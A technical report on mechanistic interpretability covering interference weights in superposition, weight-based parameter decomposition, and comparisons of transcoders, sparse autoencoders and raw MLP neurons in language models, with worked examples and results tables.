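Passing both tests still leaves the computation unexplained. Suppose a layer reads feature A, "the current word is 'Python'", and feature C, "the text is about snakes", and writes feature T, "a programming language". It has two neurons:

T = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A + C − 1).

Turning on A raises T from 0 to 1 when C is absent, but leaves T at 0 when C is present, because the second neuron cancels the first. An attribution, which estimates how much of an output on one input came from one feature, would assign A an effect of 1 in a text without C and 0 in a text with C. The directions of A and T and their readouts are the same in both texts, so a list of stored features does not show that A's effect on T depends on C.

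For any one input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the layer acts like a fixed matrix. Another input turns on different neurons, which changes the matrix. (With GELU the change is gradual.) In this example, C has a sensible reason to affect T, but when features share neurons, C could also be an unrelated feature that happens to switch on the same neuron. An explanation of the layer therefore has to include the other features that reach its neurons, at least those that can occur together with A.

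### Deriving a virtual weight

Some paths through a transformer contain no neurons. For example, an MLP in layer 3 can write a feature to the stream that a neuron in layer 8 reads directly. The strength of this connection, called a virtual weight, is the same for every input if we ignore normalisation. To compute it, we take the direction in which the first feature is written, pass it through any matrices on the path, and project the result onto the direction of the second feature.

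Overlapping directions contaminate virtual weights. Suppose that a model without superposition would connect A to X with a weight of 2 and B to Y with a weight of 1, and would leave A and Y, and B and X, unconnected. These are the ideal weights. With superposition, let A and B have the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6, and let X and Y have the same two directions, x and y, in the output space. A matrix that stores both connections is

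W = 2xaᵀ + ybᵀ.

The virtual weight from A to X is then

xᵀWa = 2(x · x)(a · a) + (x · y)(b · a) = 2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.36.

The same calculation for all four pairs gives:

| Pair | Ideal weight | Contribution of A to X | Contribution of B to Y | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 2.36 |
| A to Y | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| B to X | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| B to Y | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.72 |

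Two of the virtual weights connect unrelated features, and both are larger than the weight for the real connection from B to Y. Someone who knew all four directions exactly but looked only at the virtual weights would get the circuit wrong.

Chris Olah gives the general rule in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). Each ideal weight leaks into every other virtual weight in proportion to the overlap between the two input features times the overlap between the two output features. In a real model these overlaps are much smaller than 0.6, but there are far more connections. In 2,048 dimensions, random directions overlap by about 0.022. If A has 1,000 real connections of strength 1, their leaks into the virtual weight from A to an unrelated feature typically add up to √1,000 × 0.022, or about 0.7. A million connections between other pairs of features would contribute about 0.5.

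### Interference weights in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that exist only because features overlap. It studies these weights in the network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress and restore a list of features. In that network, the product WᵀW holds one virtual weight for each pair of input and output features, and ideally each feature would connect only to itself.

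Their first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. To tell real weights from interference, they measured how much the loss changed when they removed each virtual weight. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

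A second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, had to compute a sparse random set of connections between features instead of copying each feature. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, as in the calculation above, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

Olah and colleagues see the same patterns in the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied with SAEs. The path from a latent to the output token scores is linear apart from a normalisation, so each latent has one virtual weight per token. For a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the weights for plausible tokens overlap in size with those for implausible ones. This is suggestive, but nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model, and similar plots could have other causes. The researchers describe the note as very preliminary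 and ask readers to treat all of its claims with low confidence.

Another obstacle is scale, since a dictionary of 10 million latents has 100 trillion pairs, far too many to remove one at a time. Olah and colleagues therefore compared signs of a real weight that take less computation to check, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. One can also give more weight to pairs of features that are often active together, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result then depends on the texts used to count them. Virtual weights adjusted this way no longer describe the model independently of any data, which was part of their appeal.

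Removing weights one at a time also misses their joint effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns a ranking of the virtual weights and keeps only the top ones. In the toy model with 128 features, discarding the rest sometimes reduced the loss below that of the original network.

Interference can also be helpful. A virtual weight from "December" to "Christmas" may come from the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe, and still improve predictions. Whether a weight reflects an intended connection is therefore a separate question from whether it lowers the loss, and researchers have to decide which one they are asking.

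### Interference weights in a small language model

The 2026 follow-up *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) measures the effect on the loss in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents plus an error term, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

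One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight rarely has much effect, because other paths lower the score of "utions".

A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is the rise in loss when it is removed. Effectiveness takes much less compute to estimate for most weights, and ranking by it moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

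The size of a virtual weight was a useful but unreliable guide. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese characters and punctuation and were helpful. For a latent that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide, though some of the second latent's harmful weights ranked among its most effective.

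Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This is good evidence that most virtual weights hardly matter. But the remaining 15% amount to about 50 million numbers, 17 times as many as the model has parameters, so removing interference did not make the model small enough to read with these features. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers suspect that a better set of features would allow a shorter description.

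### Do the neurons need an explanation at all?

One can object that this approach requires too much. An MLP affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. If we know which features this vector contains and what later layers do with them, we have explained the layer's part in the prediction, even if we can't explain why a particular neuron fired.

The objection is right about what later layers receive, and that may be all we need to explain a single prediction. But knowing the updates a layer wrote on past inputs doesn't tell us what it will write for a new combination of features. In the example with eight inputs and 14 neurons, the false reading for A and D is ⅓ when A and B are active, and ⅔ when C is active too, because C shares a neuron with both A and D. A description that lists only the features in earlier updates wouldn't predict this increase.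 One that predicts the update for every such combination would be enough even if it never mentioned a neuron, but we would have to test it on those combinations.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) make a broader criticism in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*. They argue that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation, such as SAEs, tend to find features of the activations, which help to describe the statistics of activation vectors, rather than features of the model, which the model's own computations use.

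One of their examples is a layer that approximates x² by adding up ten ReLU neurons. Three neurons are enough to show the idea:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 2),

which is exact for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The neuron activations for these inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). Later layers use only the projection onto (1, 2, 2), but nothing in the activations marks this direction as special. The information is in the output matrix. With one function it is easy to look there. Chughtai and Bushnaq then imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions and write the results to a stream of 10,000 dimensions. An SAE on the neurons might find many directions that seem to relate to a function without being its output.

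This example supports studying the update instead of the neurons, but two of their other examples apply to any activation site. First, the activations may lie on a complicated curve because of a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Second, even if later layers read colour and shape separately, an SAE may still learn one latent for each coloured shape, because that requires one active latent per object instead of two.

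Several readers replied that we can test whether a latent matters by changing it and observing the output. Another argued that a latent for red squares is still useful to humans, and that we can work out the effect of "red" by combining the latents for red squares and red circles. Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that this uses information about the model's later computation to find its features, which is what they recommend. They also accept that their examples are not conclusive, and the examples don't show how often real SAEs fail in these ways. So activations are a reasonable place to look for candidate features, but the evidence for a model's own features has to come from what the model does with them.

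### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Because the weights determine the computation, one response is to decompose them directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first in a series of methods for this, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop APD, calls it a kind of "model unmerging" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which presents APD's successor, SPD, lists three conditions for the parts. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

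Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. There may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A leftover term makes the sum exact.
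2. Train a separate network to estimate, for every token, how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. An unimportant one can take any value from fully off to fully on. Choose some of these numbers at random, and others by a search for the values that change the model's output most.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original while few subcomponents are important.

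In the earlier example, 2xaᵀ and ybᵀ are two subcomponents of W. On an input with only A, ybᵀ still writes 0.6 along Y's direction. If later layers remove this interference, switching ybᵀ off leaves the output unchanged, and VPD can treat it as unused. Whether VPD counts a subcomponent as used therefore depends on its effect on the model's output, not on the size of a virtual weight.

The third step is meant to prevent a trivial solution. Without it, one could invent a separate set of weights for each training example, use only that set on that example, and reproduce the outputs without learning anything about the model. If unused parts can be turned back on in any combination, these invented sets interfere with each other and ruin the output. SPD tested only random combinations, which can miss the ones that do this.

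The model has 67 million parameters, four layers, 768 residual dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were live, and an average token used 205. They repeated the training with between half and four times as many subcomponents, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were live each time. These counts used a different threshold for "live" from the one in the main run. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

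This stability is encouraging because it suggests that the count reflects the model and not just the researchers' choice of size. However, it is a count of subcomponents, not of the model's features. Each subcomponent is a piece of a single matrix, and several may belong to one mechanism.

The loss measures how well the decomposition reproduces the model. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

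| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly off at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The harder test uses a search to choose the values for the unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, which means that some combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents can still change the predictions so much that they no longer resemble the original ones.

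Part of this may be unavoidable in a model with superposition. Suppose that 9,800 unused subcomponents each add an interference of 0.01 to some reading, with random signs. With all of them on, as in the original model, the errors mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. If a search keeps only the positive ones, the total is about 49. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that requiring complete robustness could therefore rule out good decompositions. They do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think their own decomposition should have more. Until then, calling a subcomponent "unused" means only that the ordinary ways of switching it off do little harm.

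The requirement that the parts add up is also open to some doubt. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two features share one dimension as an antipodal pair, and both must be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own part with a weight of 2, the parts would sum to 4. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated computations depending on the sign of its input. They added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages such subcomponents to split.

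As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that is important when the model completes emoticons. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", and it then did so far more often. This is good evidence that the model uses the subcomponent as they thought. But they chose an especially suitable example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

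In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls VPD more or less ready for models that people care about. That seems optimistic given the results of the adversarial search, and VPD has so far done little to explain what happens at the neurons. It splits an MLP's input and output matrices into parts, but the GELU between them still mixes everything that reaches a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from these attributions alone.

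In a preliminary measurement of how subcomponents interact at the neurons, most pairs in the first layer interacted weakly. Many of the strong interactions there were either within groups that seem to form one mechanism or involved a few very active subcomponents. The second layer had many more strong interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that the decomposition of that layer is faulty.

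## Transcoders compared with raw neurons

Researchers can trace a computation through an MLP layer without explaining its neurons by replacing the layer with a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Two studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that this replacement is necessary. Arora and colleagues traced grammatical behaviour through a small number of ordinary neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

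### One direction in, one direction out

The first detailed test of transcoders came from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. For an MLP input x, their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z holds the strengths of the latents. Latent i reads the stream along its encoder direction eᵢ (a row of W_enc) and writes along its decoder direction dᵢ (a column of W_dec). Training minimises

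|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ.

An SAE has the same two formulas but reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder latent describes a step of computation. An ideal transcoder latent for "social security" would read the directions for "the current word is 'security'" and "the previous word is 'social'", and write the direction for the phrase.

A transcoder could simplify the layer in the previous section that computed T = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A + C − 1), where A was "the current word is 'Python'", C was "the text is about snakes" and T was "a programming language". It could replace both neurons with one latent, T = ReLU(A − C), which gives the same answer whenever A and C are each 0 or 1. The latent's input weights, 1 for A and −1 for C, are the same in every text and show that A raises T and C suppresses it. The two formulas can differ at other values. If A and C are both ½, the original layer outputs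 ½ and the transcoder outputs 0.

### Why an attribution splits into two factors

Suppose latent j belongs to a later layer's transcoder. Before its ReLU, its value is eⱼ · x + bⱼ, where x is the residual stream at that layer. The stream is the sum of the embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of earlier layers. If we replace each earlier MLP output with its transcoder's output, Σ zᵢdᵢ + b_dec, and multiply out, we get

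eⱼ · x + bⱼ = Σ zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ) + terms for the embedding, attention and constants.

Latent i therefore contributes zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ), where zᵢ is its activation, which depends on the text, and dᵢ · eⱼ is a product of fixed weights. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, latent i contributes 1.5 on a text where its activation is 3, and 0.5 on a text where its activation is 1.

SAE latents on either side of an MLP don't allow this split, because the path between them runs through the neurons. The usual estimate multiplies the earlier latent's activation by the later latent's slope with respect to it, and this slope depends on which neurons are active. The direct path from one transcoder latent to another contains no neurons, but an indirect path through an intermediate latent contains a ReLU, so researchers follow it one step at a time.

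Multiplying a latent's encoder direction by every token's embedding similarly shows which tokens activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what transcoder latents respond to without reading the texts that activated them. They traced one latent in the ninth layer back to earlier latents for a semicolon at the current token and for a year, a surname and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the latent responded to semicolons between academic citations, and its strongest examples confirmed this. They used activations on the unread texts as well as the fixed weights, so the result does not show that the weights alone are enough to identify a latent.

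### What the approximation leaves out

The split treats attention patterns as fixed. If a latent influences a later token through an attention head, the formula multiplies its contribution by the head's attention score but does not explain why the head attended to that token. The normalisation before each layer also rescales every contribution by a factor that depends on the whole residual stream. The fixed products are virtual weights, so they include interference between overlapping directions.

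A transcoder also reproduces the layer's output only approximately. To account for the difference on a given text, researchers add an error node, an unexplained vector equal to MLP(x) − TC(x). *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this for SAEs, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the output on one text. With error nodes, the graph matches the model's output exactly, but it doesn't explain what the error nodes contribute.

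Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score estimates how much of the input's influence on the output passes through latents instead of error nodes. Across nine transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, the median score ranged from 0.40 to 0.66, so the latents leave much of the influence in these graphs unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that several layers build up together. However, the latent might write a result directly to a later layer when the model computes that result in several steps, just as a crosscoder can hide a step of computation.

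In two cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more of their output to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across models and layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's own computation. But a feature spread over neurons in several layers, which the method is meant to capture, could produce the same correlation.

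### Comparisons with SAEs

The comparisons with SAEs mostly favour transcoders, but they are less decisive than they look. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. At the same number of active latents, replacing an MLP with its transcoder raised the model's loss by no more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction, even though the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. However, the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used it for SAEs too, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well or better.

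They also judged 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from Pythia 410M without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference that could easily be chance. But 16 of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder latents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose in which transcoders scored higher than SAEs on standard interpretability tests. But they suggest, without having tested it, that SAEs on the MLP output may be a better basis for attribution graphs, because these SAEs learn fewer copies of neurons and require fewer resources.

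Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder latents directly with neurons. GPT-2 small completes the text "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a year after 37, and its eleventh MLP contributes heavily to this prediction. They kept the latents or neurons whose activations varied most across 100 such texts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved the behaviour better than the neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance much worse because it raised the scores of all the years about equally.

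This test probably favoured the transcoder. With every latent at zero, a transcoder still outputs its constant b_dec, which can hold much of the layer's average output. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average contribution. Setting each neuron to its average activation would have been a fairer test.

### Two counts of neurons for the same grammatical task

Marks and colleagues gave a more general reason for avoiding neurons. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which the model should follow with "is" and "are" respectively. About 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of the model's performance, while circuits built from SAE latents explained most of it with fewer than 100 nodes. On the same benchmark, however, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour of Llama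 3.1 8B.

Both studies measure the share of performance that a circuit preserves, called faithfulness. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged).

For example, if the correct verb's score exceeds the incorrect verb's by 4 points in the full model, 3 in the circuit alone, and 0 in the model with everything averaged, faithfulness is 0.75.

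The two counts are not directly comparable, because the studies differ in what they call a neuron as well as in the model and the attribution method:

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| "Neurons" | Coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | MLP activations just before the output matrix |
| Attribution method | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and RelP |
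| Result for neurons | About 1,500 explain half the performance | About 200 give near-perfect faithfulness |

None of the coordinates in the first study are MLP neurons in the usual sense. Nothing makes them natural units, so a feature's direction will usually be spread over many of them. In Pythia 70M's 512-dimensional stream, the largest 60 or so coordinates of a random direction account for half its squared length. So a count of 1,500 coordinates across several sites and token positions is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how many MLP neurons the model uses.

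Researchers use the attribution method to decide which units enter the circuit. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two inputs by the average slope of the output over that change. Both studies estimate this average from slopes at ten points. RelP, from *RelP* (2025), needs only one backward pass. It freezes parts of the nonlinear operations so that the contributions add up to the output.

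For example, the SiLU function in Llama's MLPs outputs x times a gate between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying x by the slope at that point gives a contribution of 2.18, which is more than the output, because the slope also includes how the gate changes with x. RelP treats the gate as a constant 0.88, so the contribution is exactly 1.76. When a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, RelP gives each half the credit, since giving both full credit would count the product twice.

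Arora and colleagues varied the choice of activations and the attribution method separately in the same model. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap. Most of the difference therefore came from the choice of activations, and the rest from the attribution method.

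The SAE circuits also relied partly on error nodes. Each error node in Pythia 70M holds a vector of 512 numbers, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be compared fairly with a neuron. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits' performance fell severely.

### What a small neuron circuit shows

The neurons in a small circuit can each have more than one meaning. The benchmark sentences follow fixed templates, and everything outside the circuit keeps its average value for those sentences. A neuron in the circuit might respond to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, but the formulas never appear in these sentences. Grammatical number is also common and useful, and in the toy models, common, useful features were the most likely to get their own neurons.

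*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) extends the result to Pythia 1B, the model used as an example throughout this report. It finds that a sparse circuit of attention heads and neurons captures most of the model's agreement behaviour. It also finds that, during training, the relevant neurons become fewer and change their connections as a different head takes over carrying the subject's grammatical number.

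Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step reasoning task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attributions, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer, usually as expected. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

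These neurons matter, but their descriptions are often broader or narrower than their role in the circuit. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The circuits are also hard to read as a whole. For the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

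Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested neurons outside circuit analysis. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ye and colleagues ignored weak activations and treated the rest as SAE latents. These thresholded neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. This suggests that part of the advantage of SAEs in earlier comparisons came from removing weak activations, which researchers can also do with neurons.

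### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons are often good enough, transcoders might be learning them. To find out, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 publicly released transcoders with the neurons in the same layers. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

All of these models have gated MLPs. Each neuron takes two readings of the stream, u along a direction w_up and g along a direction w_gate, and outputs roughly u × g when g is large and positive. A small change in the input changes this output by u times the change along w_gate plus g times the change along w_up. If u and g are about equal in size, the neuron responds most to w_up + w_gate when u is positive and to w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive outputs and one for negative outputs.

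They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder is close to one of these two input directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional stream of Gemma 3 4B have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't arise by chance.

The table gives results for four Gemma 3 transcoders, each with 262,144 latents. The second and third columns use a threshold of 0.6 at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last two use 0.7 and average over many layers.

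| Model size | Share of latents | Share of activations | Share of activations, first half of layers | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features account for a much larger share of activations than of latents because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. They are also more common in later layers of most models. The exceptions are Qwen 3 1.7B, where their share of activations falls from 26% in the first half of the layers to 14% in the second, and Gemma 2 2B, where it falls from 43% to 35%.

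The share of latents that count as neuron features rises in larger Gemma models because the dictionaries stay the same size while the number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504. In the largest model, about 97,000 latents count as neuron features. That is more than two for each sign of each neuron, so many of them must be near-copies. The share of activations rises with model size in the third column but not steadily in the last one, so the effect of model size may depend on the layer and the threshold.

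Neuron features also behave like their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a neuron's activation to predict whether the matching latent would fire on a token, and scored the predictions by AUC. This is the probability that a random token where the latent fires gets a higher score than a random token where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was 0.977. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the latents fired on about a third as many tokens as their neurons, as expected of a copy with a higher threshold.

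### Training the same transcoder twice

A latent that reflects something in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of active latents per token, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as stable if the second run produced a latent with similar encoder and decoder directions.

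| Latents in the transcoder | Stable latents | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

A transcoder about 32 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many stable latents. At every size, roughly half or more of the stable latents were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP.

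The results for JumpReLU transcoders, which use learned thresholds instead, don't support such a strong conclusion. Of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were stable but only about 13,000 were neuron features. At least 80% of the stable latents were therefore something else, and the paper does not explain what. This matters because most of the publicly released transcoders in the study also use JumpReLU.

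The instability of TopK transcoders may also come partly from their training. Many of their latents other than neuron features stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. These latents will differ between runs because their starting directions differ. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents moved far from their starting directions.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to neuron directions, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Random initialization may therefore hide some of the similarity between latents and neurons, but the result also means that the number of matches depends on training choices as well as on the model.

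### Matching the layer's response to small changes

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose features A and B always occur together at the same strength, and the layer outputs A. A transcoder that outputs ½A + ½B is then correct on every ordinary input. But if we raise A alone by 0.1, the layer's output rises by 0.1 and the transcoder's by only 0.05.

Comparing the layer's Jacobian with the transcoder's reveals such errors. The Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. In the example, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (½, ½), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. For a ReLU transcoder, the Jacobian is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active latents.

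In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. The transcoder's neuron features alone did just as well, while its other latents alone reached a similarity of about 0.05. In later layers, an equal number of each layer's most active neurons matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

The low overall score is a serious problem for using a transcoder to predict the effect of small changes to the stream. The difference between the two groups of latents is less surprising, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a latent that copies a neuron's input and output directions adds nearly the same term. Neuron features therefore have some advantage by definition. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, so it can't show how well a latent predicts the effect of removing a feature completely.

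### Better predictions or better reconstructions

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well a small number of neurons can approximate a whole layer's output. On each token, they kept the most active neurons, typically between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was at first larger than the variance of the layer's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

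They then trained a linear correction for each layer, a single matrix that transforms the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the originals than with transcoders, and this held across models. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately. Adding a linear path from the layer's input to its output improved the neurons' reconstruction but not the predictions.

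Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour. This inference is plausible because later layers may ignore many differences in an MLP's output. But they trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, while a standard transcoder learns only to reproduce the layer's output. To show that neurons are the better basis, they would have to give the transcoders the same additional training.

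Other measures don't clearly favour either transcoders or neurons. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. In an interpretability test, a language model received ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to match a further excerpt to the correct unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. This suggests that many neurons have further meanings at weaker activations.

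### A smaller layer learning from a larger one

Shabalin and Piotrowski created a case in which the functions to learn were known and outnumbered the neurons. They trained smaller gated MLPs to reproduce the output of a 10,240-neuron MLP from Gemma 3 4B. When the new MLP was half the size of the original, 28.2% of the original neurons had a close match in it, and at a quarter of the size, 6.3% did. The share was 72.6% when the new MLP was the same size as the original.

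The smaller layers reproduced the output better than these shares suggest. Even the smallest, with an eighth as many neurons, left only about 15% of the variance unexplained. To see whether the layer with a quarter as many neurons represented some original neurons without giving each its own neuron, the researchers tested how well its output along an original neuron's direction distinguished the tokens on which that neuron had been among the 32 most active. By this measure, the layer represented 9% of the original neurons with a similar neuron of its own and another 7% without one.

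One of the original neurons responds to opening brackets. No neuron in the smaller layer closely matches it, but neurons for dashes, commas and digits together push the output in the right direction. This neuron sharing arose in training. It does not count as superposition in the strict sense, which requires more functions than neurons, because 16% of 10,240 is about 1,640 functions and the smaller layer has 2,560 neurons.

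### Word pairs in the first six layers

When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neurons with single transcoder latents on 113 classification tasks, the neurons did at least as well on average in every model. The transcoders did consistently better only on tasks that involved recognising word pairs, such as those for which Gurnee and colleagues had found shared neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 word pairs from web text. For each pair, half the examples contained the pair and the rest contained only one of its words.

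For each pair, they selected the best units from the first six layers and trained a classifier on them. They also checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best single unit contained the pair. The AUC columns give the range over the six layers.

| Units | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.0% |
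| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in routed experts | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 20.1% |

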